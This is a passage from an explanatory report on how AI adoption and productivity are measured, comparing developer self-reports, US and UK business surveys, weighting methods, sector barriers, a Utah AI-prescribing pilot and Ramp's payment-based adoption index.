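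People can also misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, the research organisation METR found that developers who felt faster with AI were actually slower. In May 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own research staff, who knew the earlier result well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Self-reports can also change abruptly. In Atlassian's 2025 survey, 68% of developers reported that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later the share had fallen to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25%, according to Inside IT. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the benefits of AI fell sharply while the models were improving quickly.

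The two samples are only roughly comparable. In March 2025 Wakefield Research, a polling firm, surveyed 3,500 people in six countries for Atlassian, and half of them were managers. The 2026 survey covered about 1,100 practitioners and 400 leaders. Sampling error can't explain a drop of 42 points, and neither can the smaller share of managers, since 70% of the managers surveyed in 2025 gave much the same answer about their teams. A change in the question or in how Atlassian found its respondents might explain part of the drop, but Inside IT's article describes neither.

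The 2025 figure seems to have been too high to begin with. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average developer claimed to save about 15 hours a week. Someone who saves 15 hours out of 40 could produce 60% more, and managers would notice a gain that large without a survey. Earlier figures are no more reliable. Atlassian's 2024 survey asked developers how much AI had improved productivity, and 38% answered "moderately", "very" or "extremely", while another 32% answered "slightly". When Atlassian compares these results with 2025, it says only 38% reported saving any time, so it seems to have counted those who answered "slightly" as saving nothing.

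DX's *The AI efficiency plateau* avoids the sampling problem by following the same developers, at more than 500 companies, from May 2025 to April 2026. Of those who reached the top band, saving six or more hours a week, 66% later reported saving less. DX suggests that people get used to the new speed and start comparing themselves with last quarter instead of with life before AI. Part of the fall is to be expected, since people who have just had their best quarter will mostly have worse ones afterwards. DX reports that savings for developers as a whole rose every quarter, the opposite of Atlassian's result.

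Developers probably find the question hard to answer. In the same 2026 survey, 87% agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, so it seems unlikely that they had lost most of their gains. The fall from 68% to 26% is weak evidence that AI became less useful, as the earlier rise was of a breakthrough.

### What early users can see

Testimony has the advantage of speed. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* shows that in late February 2026 the official US productivity figures for 2025 had not yet come out, and the latest estimate of AI's share of working hours dated from the middle of 2025. Shumer was describing what he had done that Monday. Surveys also average the answers of people who use very different tools. Shumer said the free versions of chatbots were more than a year behind the paid ones, so a typical user's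 disappointment may reflect an older model.

One well-documented case can refute the claim that AI cannot do a certain job, but it can't show how soon the job will change at most firms, because that depends on firms the case doesn't cover. Early users can, however, report which obstacle comes next. In June 2026 Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that checking it, reviewing it and keeping it secure had become the bottlenecks. Her admission and Siemiatkowski's deserve extra weight because both had commercial reasons to present AI more favorably.

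### What makes a case report informative

A report that "our handlers save five hours a week" is nearly useless for timing, even if everyone involved is honest. It would be much more useful for Marlow to report that a claim took 5.0 hours of staff time in the year before the change and 4.6 hours six months after, averaged across all 400 handlers, including those who never opened the tool. Marlow could add that a year later the average was still 4.6 hours and customers were disputing no more settlements than before. This report would have a baseline, a stated denominator and a later follow-up, and it would be based on finished claims instead of how fast people feel they work. Something else, such as a quiet year for storms, could still explain the drop, but an outsider would be able to check for that.

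A representative survey can supply some of what most public case studies lack. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, combines telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, longer interviews with 50 of them and case studies of seven organisations that use AI. The seven include a mid-sized hotel and a mid-sized coach company, a useful change from software start-ups. Readers can compare the hotel's account with the survey to judge how common its experience is, and can compare the survey with an earlier wave from 2025. The coach company's case study covers the barriers to wider use as well as the impact. Because all seven organisations are adopters, a hotel that looked at AI and decided to wait can appear only in the survey and the longer interviews.

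## Surveys of how many firms use AI

Three representative surveys run within weeks of each other in late 2025 gave four estimates of US AI adoption: 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%. Allen (2026) compared the surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau), December 2025 | Someone at the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
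| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individual workers | Generative AI for their own job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed), November 2025 | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | 54% of workers are at such firms |
| The same survey | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% of workers are at such firms |

### How the three surveys work

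The Census survey is by far the largest. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers every year, splits it into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so each firm is contacted every twelve weeks. Taking part is voluntary, and Allen puts replies at about 20,000 a round in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the firms contacted. Most of the 24 questions cover topics such as demand and hiring, which helps in measuring AI use because a firm with no interest in AI has as much reason to reply as any other.

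The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming use to study the spread of generative AI, samples people instead of firms. It has included questions about AI every quarter since August 2024, and they usually get 5,000 to 6,000 responses. The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

In November 2025, 1,032 senior executives answered the AI questions in the Atlanta Fed's monthly survey. They selected the technologies their firms were using from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A company with a warehouse robot and no chatbot therefore counts towards the 78% but not the 54%.

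The percentages also measure different things. Suppose Marlow Mutual had 600 staff in November 2025 and 150 of them used a chatbot for work. The Census figure counts Marlow as one firm, with the same weight as a bakery that employs three people. An employment-weighted figure, like the Atlanta Fed's, counts all 600 staff as working at a firm that uses AI. The population survey would count only the 150 who used the chatbot.

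Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and the population survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The Atlanta Fed's figure is best read as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

### A new question in November 2025

The Census Bureau's old question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a narrow wording meant to exclude incidental uses such as drafting emails. Ramp, a company that manages other firms' spending, objected in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software business could hardly tell whether the question applied to it. The wording also missed AI in finance, sales and customer service. When the Bureau widened the question to all business functions in November 2025, the national share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and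 Employment*, 2026).

The effect differed greatly between industries. Allen found that reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, which include lawyers, accountants and consultants, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing. The percentage increase was larger in manufacturing, 159% against 47%, because reported use started lower there. These increases mean that reported use went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Many law firms that drafted contracts with a chatbot could say yes to the old question because they were plainly producing a service, but a manufacturer whose sales staff used the same chatbot probably said no.

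These jumps are very weak evidence of how many firms took up AI that autumn. A government shutdown stopped the survey from the start of October to mid-November, and the new wording was introduced when it resumed, so the two series don't overlap. Joining them into one line makes adoption appear to nearly double in a couple of months.

The old series had already caused confusion in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data that appeared to show adoption falling among large companies. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, it showed that under the new wording, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using AI had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The question changed too soon for anyone to learn whether the 2025 dip was real, but adoption did not go into a long decline.

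### The latest Census readings

Kent Applied's table of the Census results starts at 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and reaches 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The next two readings were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0%.

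According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9% of businesses now say they do not know whether they use AI. Allen's figure for late 2025 was 10 to 11%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

The renaming doesn't seem to have changed the share of firms answering yes by much. The first two groups of firms to see the new name had last answered twelve weeks earlier, when the survey still used the term AI. Reported use rose from 21.8% to 24.2% in one group and from 22.4% to 25.0% in the other, close to the trend over the summer. But the Bureau changed its examples at the same time, and they now include marketing, coding and pricing. The new examples may have reminded some firms of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, and so hidden a drop caused by the new name.

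Over the past year the Census figure has risen by about eight points. If it went on rising in a straight line, half of US firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. In the Atlanta Fed's sample, by contrast, 69% of firms were already using some form of AI in November 2025. Adoption seldom follows a straight line for long, so the 2029 date is only an illustration, but it means that two carefully run surveys can put the same milestone at least four years apart. (For the next six months, firms' own plans have lately been a fair guide, as TechInformed reports from a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.)

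The surveys are much more consistent in showing that AI use is rising. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by almost ten percentage points in the year to November 2025. In the UK, where the Bank of England runs a similar panel of executives, Yotzov and colleagues found that the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year.

### Counting firms and counting jobs

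The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Because most firms are small, growth among larger firms has a limited effect on the share of all firms that use AI, even when it affects many workers.

The next table combines Allen's figures for the sizes of US firms with illustrative adoption rates, chosen to be close to Census readings.

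| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms:

0.95 × 17 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 ≈ 18%

For the employment-weighted rate, use the share of employment instead:

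0.266 × 17 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 ≈ 30%

The same survey answers can give different adoption rates, depending on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses Census data and reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

That is still well below 78%. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and smaller firms stayed at the rates in the table, the employment-weighted figure would be about 66%. For the Atlanta Fed's figure to reach 78%, smaller firms in its survey must also report using AI far more often than those in the Census survey.

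The 69% for the Atlanta Fed's sample supports this, because it counts every firm equally. Large firms are heavily overrepresented in the sample, where 27% of firms have at least 250 employees. But if the sample's firms used AI at the rates in the table, only about 27% of them would use it. Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because of differences in samples and units of analysis. That seems to overstate the effect of those differences on the gap between 18% and 78%, since weighting accounts for about 14 of the 60 points.

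The list of technologies also explains part of the gap. Counting only text generation with language models lowers the Atlanta Fed's figure by 24 points, from 78% to 54%. The difference in definition accounts for fewer than 24 points, because the Census Bureau also gave machine learning as an example of AI and some of the same firms would have said yes to its question. The remaining gap of at least 22 points must come from who answers and what they think counts as using AI.

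### Who answers, and what they leave out

The Census Bureau sends its survey invitation to the business, and the person who fills in the form may not know whether colleagues in other departments use AI. If every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI, the Census figure would have been 28 or 29% instead of 18%.

Other firms probably answer no when the true answer is yes. In November 2025, 35% of workers in the population survey had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. If firms reported every use, at least 35% of workers would be at firms that reported using AI. Bonney and colleagues' employment-weighted figure from the Census survey is 32%. The surveys cover slightly different people, since the Census survey leaves out farms, public administration and businesses without employees. Still, the Census figure should be clearly higher, because a firm counts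 as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI. Many people evidently use AI at firms that report none.

Some workers use chatbots without telling their managers. Early workplace surveys found a fair amount of this "shadow AI", although Allen doubts that it still explains much of the disagreement, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. A firm may also know about the chatbots but think them too trivial to report. Allen suggests that people who remember the old Census question may still have more substantial uses in mind when they answer the new one.

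Low response is a separate problem. The Bureau adjusts its results for differences in response between states, sectors and three size classes, but it can't adjust for firms' interest in technology, which may also affect whether they reply. If 22% of firms use AI, and 12% of them reply to the survey compared with 10% of other firms, AI users will make up about 25% of the replies.

Executives should know more about their firms than whoever answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives for its panel by telephone, checks their identities and doesn't pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. Yotzov and colleagues also show that the panel's answers about sales and employment have closely followed the national statistics for ten years. This is good evidence that those answers are reliable, though weaker evidence for the answers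 about AI, since a finance director can look up last year's sales but has no record of who used a chatbot.

Survey respondents also face pressure to give the expected answer, and that answer has probably changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, many companies worried about security, so people had a reason not to admit using it. Allen points out that senior leaders may now feel they have to present AI as part of their drive for efficiency. This would raise reported use in surveys of executives in particular, but no one has measured by how much.

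### What executives say AI has done

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions. The share of firms using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of these executives, 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour and 7% used it for more than five hours.

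The nine in ten who saw no effect on employment or productivity, defined as sales per employee, were looking back over three years. On average, executives credited AI with a 0.29% productivity gain over that period.

That average is approximate because executives chose from five bands, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred had doubled its productivity and the others had gained nothing, the true average would be 1%, but this method would give less than 0.1%. The survey is good evidence that the typical firm had changed little by the start of 2026. But a few firms that had changed completely would barely affect its average, and it can't include companies that don't exist yet.

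The Census Bureau has twice asked a much larger sample how AI affected total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 95.7% of answers were "no change", 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% reported no change. Reported use more than tripled between the two surveys, partly because of the new wording, but the answers about jobs hardly changed.

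The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger effects over the next three years. They predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, and American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3%. Even so, 60% of firms expect no effect on productivity. A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, which most rich countries would welcome but which is far short of an economic takeoff. American employees who answered the same questions expected smaller productivity gains and thought that AI would add jobs.

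Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, productivity, and work*, asked 734 US finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate an implied productivity gain. For example, if an executive said that AI had made staff 5% more productive but had raised revenue by only 1% and left employment unchanged, the implied gain would be about 1%. Across the survey, the implied gain was about 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected in 2026. The gains that executives reported directly were consistently larger.

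Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects improvements that have not yet reached revenue, including better quality, and they compare it with Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve. They may be right, but the executives may also be overrating AI, as METR's developers did when they felt faster but were slower. The implied gain also depends on executives' opinions of how much revenue was due to AI, so it isn't a measurement in the ordinary sense. Real improvements can also fail to show up in revenue. If Marlow and all its rivals settle claims faster and compete by cutting premiums, revenue per employee may not rise even though claims per hour do.

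The two executive surveys also give quite different impressions of how soon AI's effects will become noticeable, although economists from the Atlanta Fed worked on both. US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey credited AI with less than 0.3% over three years, while the finance chiefs' answers implied twice that in 2025 alone. The executives in the first survey expected 2.3% over the next three years, while the finance chiefs expected 1.8% in a single year.

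They differ less on depth of use. Baslandze and colleagues found that many firms had adopted AI but spent little on it per employee. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones, so most of the money went on things a firm can buy without rebuilding its own systems. The gains came mainly from better products and from reaching customers more effectively. The finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

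### Surveys of large and well-funded firms

The highest adoption figures usually come from samples that aren't designed to represent ordinary firms. In an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich notes that the survey covers 1,719 people in 97 countries, and that 36% of them work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In the US, fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees. An official survey, such as the one from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is a safer source for a national figure outside the US.

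McKinsey's figure also has little room left to rise. Yotzov and colleagues cite 88% from McKinsey's 2025 survey, and Stanford HAI's report gives the same number, so the two are probably not independent. A measure that has been near 90% for two years can't show how quickly large companies are changing. McKinsey's question about results is more useful for that, and 37% of respondents credited AI with a positive effect on earnings, however small.

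The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, surveyed 1,666 firms with significant operations in emerging markets. Nordqvist (2026), in *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*, reports that 71% used AI. All the firms had venture capital or private equity backing, so they probably have more money and skilled staff than a typical local business. Among the adopters, 93% reported some positive effect and 54% reported improved productivity, far more than in Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

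Of the firms in the IFC survey that used AI internally, 57% were still experimenting or using it in a limited way, and 10% had embedded it across their core processes. The latter were no more than about 7% of all the firms surveyed, even though investors had picked the group for its growth prospects.

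## How uptake differs between sectors and organisations

An average adoption rate combines groups of firms that are years apart in uptake. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census working paper, puts AI adoption around the end of 2025 at 18% for US firms overall and 50 to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. On the earlier invented curve with a 90% ceiling, a group at 55% is about four years ahead of a group at 18%. But the slower firms may be on a different curve with a lower ceiling, like the corn growers of western Nebraska, and never reach 55%.

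### Sectors, sizes and business functions

The Census Bureau reported that 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI in the two weeks to 3 May 2026, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. About 42% of information firms and about 17% of retailers expected to be using AI in six months, so firms' plans did not suggest that the gap would close soon.

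Adoption also varies with firm size. In the same Census article, the rate was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* compares the national rates and finds a wider gap between industries than between large and small firms. Agriculture, transport and construction lag behind, and manufacturing is in the lower half of industries. Even among America's largest listed companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds very fast adoption in the technology sector and slow but accelerating adoption elsewhere.

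The Census Bureau asked US firms about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. At most 8% of all US firms, then, used AI in four or more. Among firms using AI, it was most common in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). It was least common in production, distribution and sourcing, according to a poster that accompanies *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A construction firm that uses a chatbot only to write brochures counts as an adopter, even though its building work hasn't changed.

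Two-thirds of the firms using AI reported that it only helped staff with their tasks. About 10% had used it to replace a task done by an employee, and 16% had used it to replace existing software or equipment.

### What makes an application fast or slow

Part of the difference between sectors comes down to what happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose a task costs h when a person does it. Handing it to AI costs c, which covers both running the model and checking the result. An error slips past the check with probability p and then costs L on average. Handing over the task saves money if

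p < (h − c) / L.

For a routine letter at Marlow Mutual, h might be $20, c $3 and L $50, so Marlow could tolerate uncaught errors in up to 34% of its letters. For a disputed claim, with h at $200, c at $120 and L at $10,000, the limit is 0.8%. If the same model handles both tasks, and its rate of uncaught errors starts at 4% on each and halves every year, AI is already worth using for the letter but won't be worth using for the disputed claim for three years.

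Whether a firm can hand over the task also depends on whether the work is physical, whether the model can access the relevant data, and whether the law requires a licensed person. A language model can work directly in text or code, but physical work still needs a person or a robot. Better models lower p, and sometimes c, but they don't change licensing rules.

The table below compares five kinds of work on these features. The entries are broad judgements, and each field contains exceptions.

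| Work | Text or code? | Checking a result | Cost of an error | Permission | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost entirely | Cheap where automated tests exist | Usually small and reversible, except in security or payments | Rarely needed | The firm's own code |
| Customer service | Mostly | Easy for simple questions, slow for difficult ones | Usually small, but repeated across many customers | Light rules in most industries | Customer and order records |
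| Law | Almost entirely | Expensive, because a lawyer has to read the sources | A lost case or a penalty | Licensed lawyers answer for the work | Confidential client files |
| Medicine | Partly | Slow, since harm may appear weeks later | Injury or death | Licences and prescribing rules | Restricted patient records |
| Construction | Only the office work | Inspection on site | Injury or expensive rebuilding | Building codes and safety rules | Scattered among contractors |

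Software has the advantage on nearly every factor that affects uptake. In Britain, 61% of information and communication businesses used AI in early 2026. Appel and colleagues found that businesses building on Anthropic's models used them mainly for tasks typical of the information sector. But that sector is only a rough proxy for software because it also includes publishers and broadcasters. Among US firms using generative AI, only 34% of those in information and 24% of those in professional and technical services had staff who used it for coding. Even in software, where work is relatively easy to check, automated tests miss some faults and people still have to review the code.

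Most industries have customer service, so statistics on AI adoption by sector don't show its use there separately. At Klarna, fifteen months passed between the company announcing its AI assistant's first results and the chief executive admitting that quality had suffered. A firm can count the chats an assistant answers on the same day, but it takes much longer to find out which customers left because of the answers.

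Legal work consists largely of text, but that alone doesn't ensure high uptake of AI. The nearest US figure for law is the adoption rate for professional services as a whole, which was about a third in late 2025. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether the brief has missed a better case can take nearly as long as doing the research from scratch. When it does, using the model saves almost no time, however good its prose is.

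DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a 2025 UK government survey, found that 88% of construction firms neither used AI nor planned to. The figure was 90% in transport and 88% in hotels and catering. At most 12% of construction firms could therefore have been users, compared with 43% in information and communication. In its summary of the advanced-manufacturing plan, the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) describes deployment in factories as patchy, especially where systems are complex, safety-critical and expensive. It adds that too many manufacturers run promising pilots and then struggle to go further.

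### Utah and permission to prescribe

In medicine, a regulator often decides when AI may do a job. In Utah, for example, a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

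The number of patients determines how quickly the service moves through the stages. If 20 patients a week used it, the first stage would last five weeks and the second another twenty. A model twice as good would take just as long, unless the state changed the rules.

Statistics give a reason for delaying the use of even a very good model. If an AI makes no serious mistakes with n patients, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. That may be good enough for a skin cream, but if one serious mistake in 10,000 patients is too many for a drug, the AI would need to treat about 30,000 patients without one. At 20 patients a week, this would take almost 29 years. Using more clinics would shorten the time, but the number of cases needed would still depend on how serious an error would be.

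Utah has also chosen carefully which tasks to give AI. It had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a doctor has made the original decision to prescribe. Nolla's AI makes that decision itself, but may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Even if the acne pilot goes well, allowing AI to prescribe antidepressants would require a separate decision, and other states would have to make their own decisions.

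### Data, skills, processes and authority

Two firms that do the same work under the same rules can also adopt AI years apart if they differ in organisational readiness, which is how far a firm already has the data, skills, processes and authority to put AI to work. For example, a rival insurer might keep each claim as searchable text under one reference number, while Marlow has scanned letters in three separate systems. Both could give their claims handlers a chatbot this week. The rival could also begin testing an agent that settles claims, but Marlow would have to sort out its records first.

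*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises several studies of past adoption that support the importance of data and skills. In France, Lo Turco and Sterlacchini found that firms were more likely to adopt AI for the first time in 2020 if, in 2018, they had data security systems, computer training for staff or a website that collected customer information. But the useful skills depend on the kind of AI. In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that science-trained workforces predicted the use of "core" AI, while graduates in other subjects predicted the use of generative AI.

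The North Carolina Department of Commerce reports that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it. Those that had made changes most often developed new workflows or trained their current staff. Most adopters have yet to start redesigning their processes, which is the slowest part of adoption if the history of the electric motor is any guide.

Uptake also depends on whether someone has to approve the purchase. Workers can use a free chatbot without a purchase order. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of this difference arises because the first question covered six months and the second only two weeks. By contrast, an agent that pays claims needs access to the payment system and a manager who will answer for its mistakes. In the 2025 British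 survey, 32% of businesses faced significant barriers to using agents, compared with 18% for text tools.

### The British government's 2026 survey

The fullest recent evidence on readiness comes from the second wave of that survey, which the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published on 29 October 2026. It is based on 3,503 telephone interviews. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology, twice the share of a year earlier.

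| Position on AI | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to adopt it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers it not relevant | 51% | 38% |

Judging by the top two rows, stated plans are a poor basis for forecasting AI adoption. If every business that planned to adopt AI in 2025 had done so, use would have reached 21%. The other 11 points, about two-thirds of the increase, must have come from businesses that had no plans to adopt AI or thought it irrelevant to them. This assumes that the two samples are comparable and ignores any firms that stopped using AI. Evidently, firms that consider AI "not relevant" can still adopt it later. They may change their minds when a competitor or software supplier shows them a use for it, or when the models become good enough for their work.

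Separate official figures show a similar trend. *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026), a summary of Office for National Statistics data by the law firm CMS, reports that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026. The number of AI technologies firms used barely changed over that time. Surveys of small businesses give higher totals, for the same reasons that American surveys disagree.

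In the government survey, uptake by sector fits the kind of work each sector does. Information and communication had the highest uptake, followed by real estate at 45%, then finance and business services at 39% each. Estate agents write many property descriptions and letters, where a clumsy sentence does little harm. (This breakdown comes partly from Dwelly, a lettings group that is building AI for property management and so has an interest in the result.) Among larger firms, 52% used AI. Most uses were simple, mainly text generation, and administration was the most common function.

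The barrier businesses named most often was limited skills, expertise or understanding of possible uses, cited by 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt. Since most adopters cite it, a lack of skills does not stop a firm from starting, though it may well keep the firm's use of AI shallow. Innovate UK's *Unlocking UK Economic Growth through AI* (2026) reports that employers are short of behavioural as well as technical skills, and that many small and medium-sized businesses are unsure how to begin.

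Non-adopters gave a different main reason, with 65% citing the lack of a clear business case or proven return. Their position resembles that of the farmer whose fields were too small for a reaper, and if their judgement is right, training would do little for them. In the American data, the most common reason for having no plans to use AI was that it was "not applicable", and the second was not knowing what AI can do. The evidence therefore gives some support to both ignorance and an informed choice to wait as explanations for late adoption, and a firm that knows little about AI can't be sure which one applies to it.

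The barriers firms cite most often may not be the ones they consider most serious. In the 2025 wave, fewer firms cited ethical concerns than a lack of need or skills, but 80% of those that did rated the concerns as significant. The next highest shares, among firms citing those barriers, were 76% for high costs and 72% for unclear regulation.

In the 2025 wave, 71% of adopters said they had considered AI for about a year before deploying it, and 11% said two years. These figures are a poor guide to the firms still waiting, because they cover only the 645 businesses that had already decided and exclude any firm that has been hesitating since 2022. Respondents also rounded to the nearest year, and one year was the shortest answer reported, so some of the 71% may have taken only a few months. The figures don't cover what happens after deployment. Among existing users, 54% felt ready to expand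 their use, while only 34% of those planning to adopt felt ready to start.

By 2026 the effects were real but small. Half of adopters reported modest productivity gains. Costs fell for 24% and rose for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations. Even if all of these were adopters, more than half of the businesses using AI did not consider it that important. Marlow would have been in this position in late 2025, when it could truthfully have reported in the survey that it used AI, but could have managed without the chatbots for a month.

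The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reports results for "intensive adopters" separately, covering barriers, impact and future plans. This makes sense because other evidence suggests that the larger effects occur among a minority of users. Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, used a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms. More than half used AI, but only about one in ten had a system tailored to their own operations. About 20% of the firms with tailored systems had reduced staff because of AI, compared with 3% of those with only generic tools. That 20% is roughly 14 firms, so the exact figure deserves little weight. In a much larger sample, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to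 report job reductions, though these were rare overall.

### Does readiness cause adoption?

Firms with good data and trained staff adopt AI sooner, but they tend to have other strengths too. In *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) note that headline adoption rates can't show whether AI is spreading evenly or staying with firms that already had an advantage. There is some reason for concern that it is staying with them. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the listed US companies adopting ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, were mostly larger, more valuable and heavier spenders on research. Such companies may have both tidy data and AI simply because they can afford them.

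The best attempt to separate the two is *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compares British firms' management scores in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. The scores come from an official survey of how firms solve problems, set targets, track performance and manage staff. They predate ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom can't have produced them. The paper also controls for productivity, size, industry, age, region and ownership, which answers the simplest version of the objection that productive firms do everything sooner.

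Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. The management score runs from 0 to 1, and a firm that scored 0.3 higher in 2020 was about 8 percentage points more likely to be using AI three years later. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 3 to 14 points. The link was stronger for AI than for the other technologies Coyle and colleagues examined, such as cloud computing and robotics. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use AI, as were those that left decisions about product development to people below head office.

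Half of the 7,525 firms in the sample said that AI was not applicable to their business, and the comparison leaves them out. If some of these were badly run firms that missed a good use for AI, the true link between management and AI use is stronger than the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because an ambitious managing director might have introduced both the targets and the AI, and the controls do not capture ambition. A trial could settle the matter by giving management training to randomly chosen firms and counting how many firms with and without the training used AI a few years later.

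Readiness probably causes some adoption, but it explains only part of the unevenness. A very well-managed building company still has fewer uses for a language model than a mediocre software company. The 8-point gap between moderately and very well-managed firms is much smaller than the 26-point gap between American information firms and retailers, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and years.

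Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms as well as at more productive ones, which further complicates the idea of readiness. A two-year-old company rarely has long customer records or a training department, so it may look less prepared than Marlow on a readiness checklist. But it has no old claims system to connect and no staff defending established procedures, and its founder can approve a purchase quickly. Some of the age difference may also reflect industry, if new firms are more often in software.

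If younger firms are more likely to use AI, the national adoption rate can rise even if no existing firm starts using it. For example, if 8% of firms close each year and the same number open, and 20% of the closing firms use AI compared with 40% of the new ones, adoption rises by 1.6 percentage points a year. This effect is slow, and it is slower still when firms are weighted by employment, because most new firms are small.

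## Records of payments and usage

Businesses also leave records of AI use when they pay for AI products and when their staff send requests to AI companies' computers. These records don't depend on anyone's memory or reading of a survey question. They are quick and detailed, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

### How Ramp counts adopters

The Ramp AI Index is a monthly estimate of the share of American businesses that pay for AI. Ramp supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can examine the merchant names and individual items on its customers' receipts and invoices. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product or service. Taken literally, this means a firm that pays for a year in advance counts in only one month.

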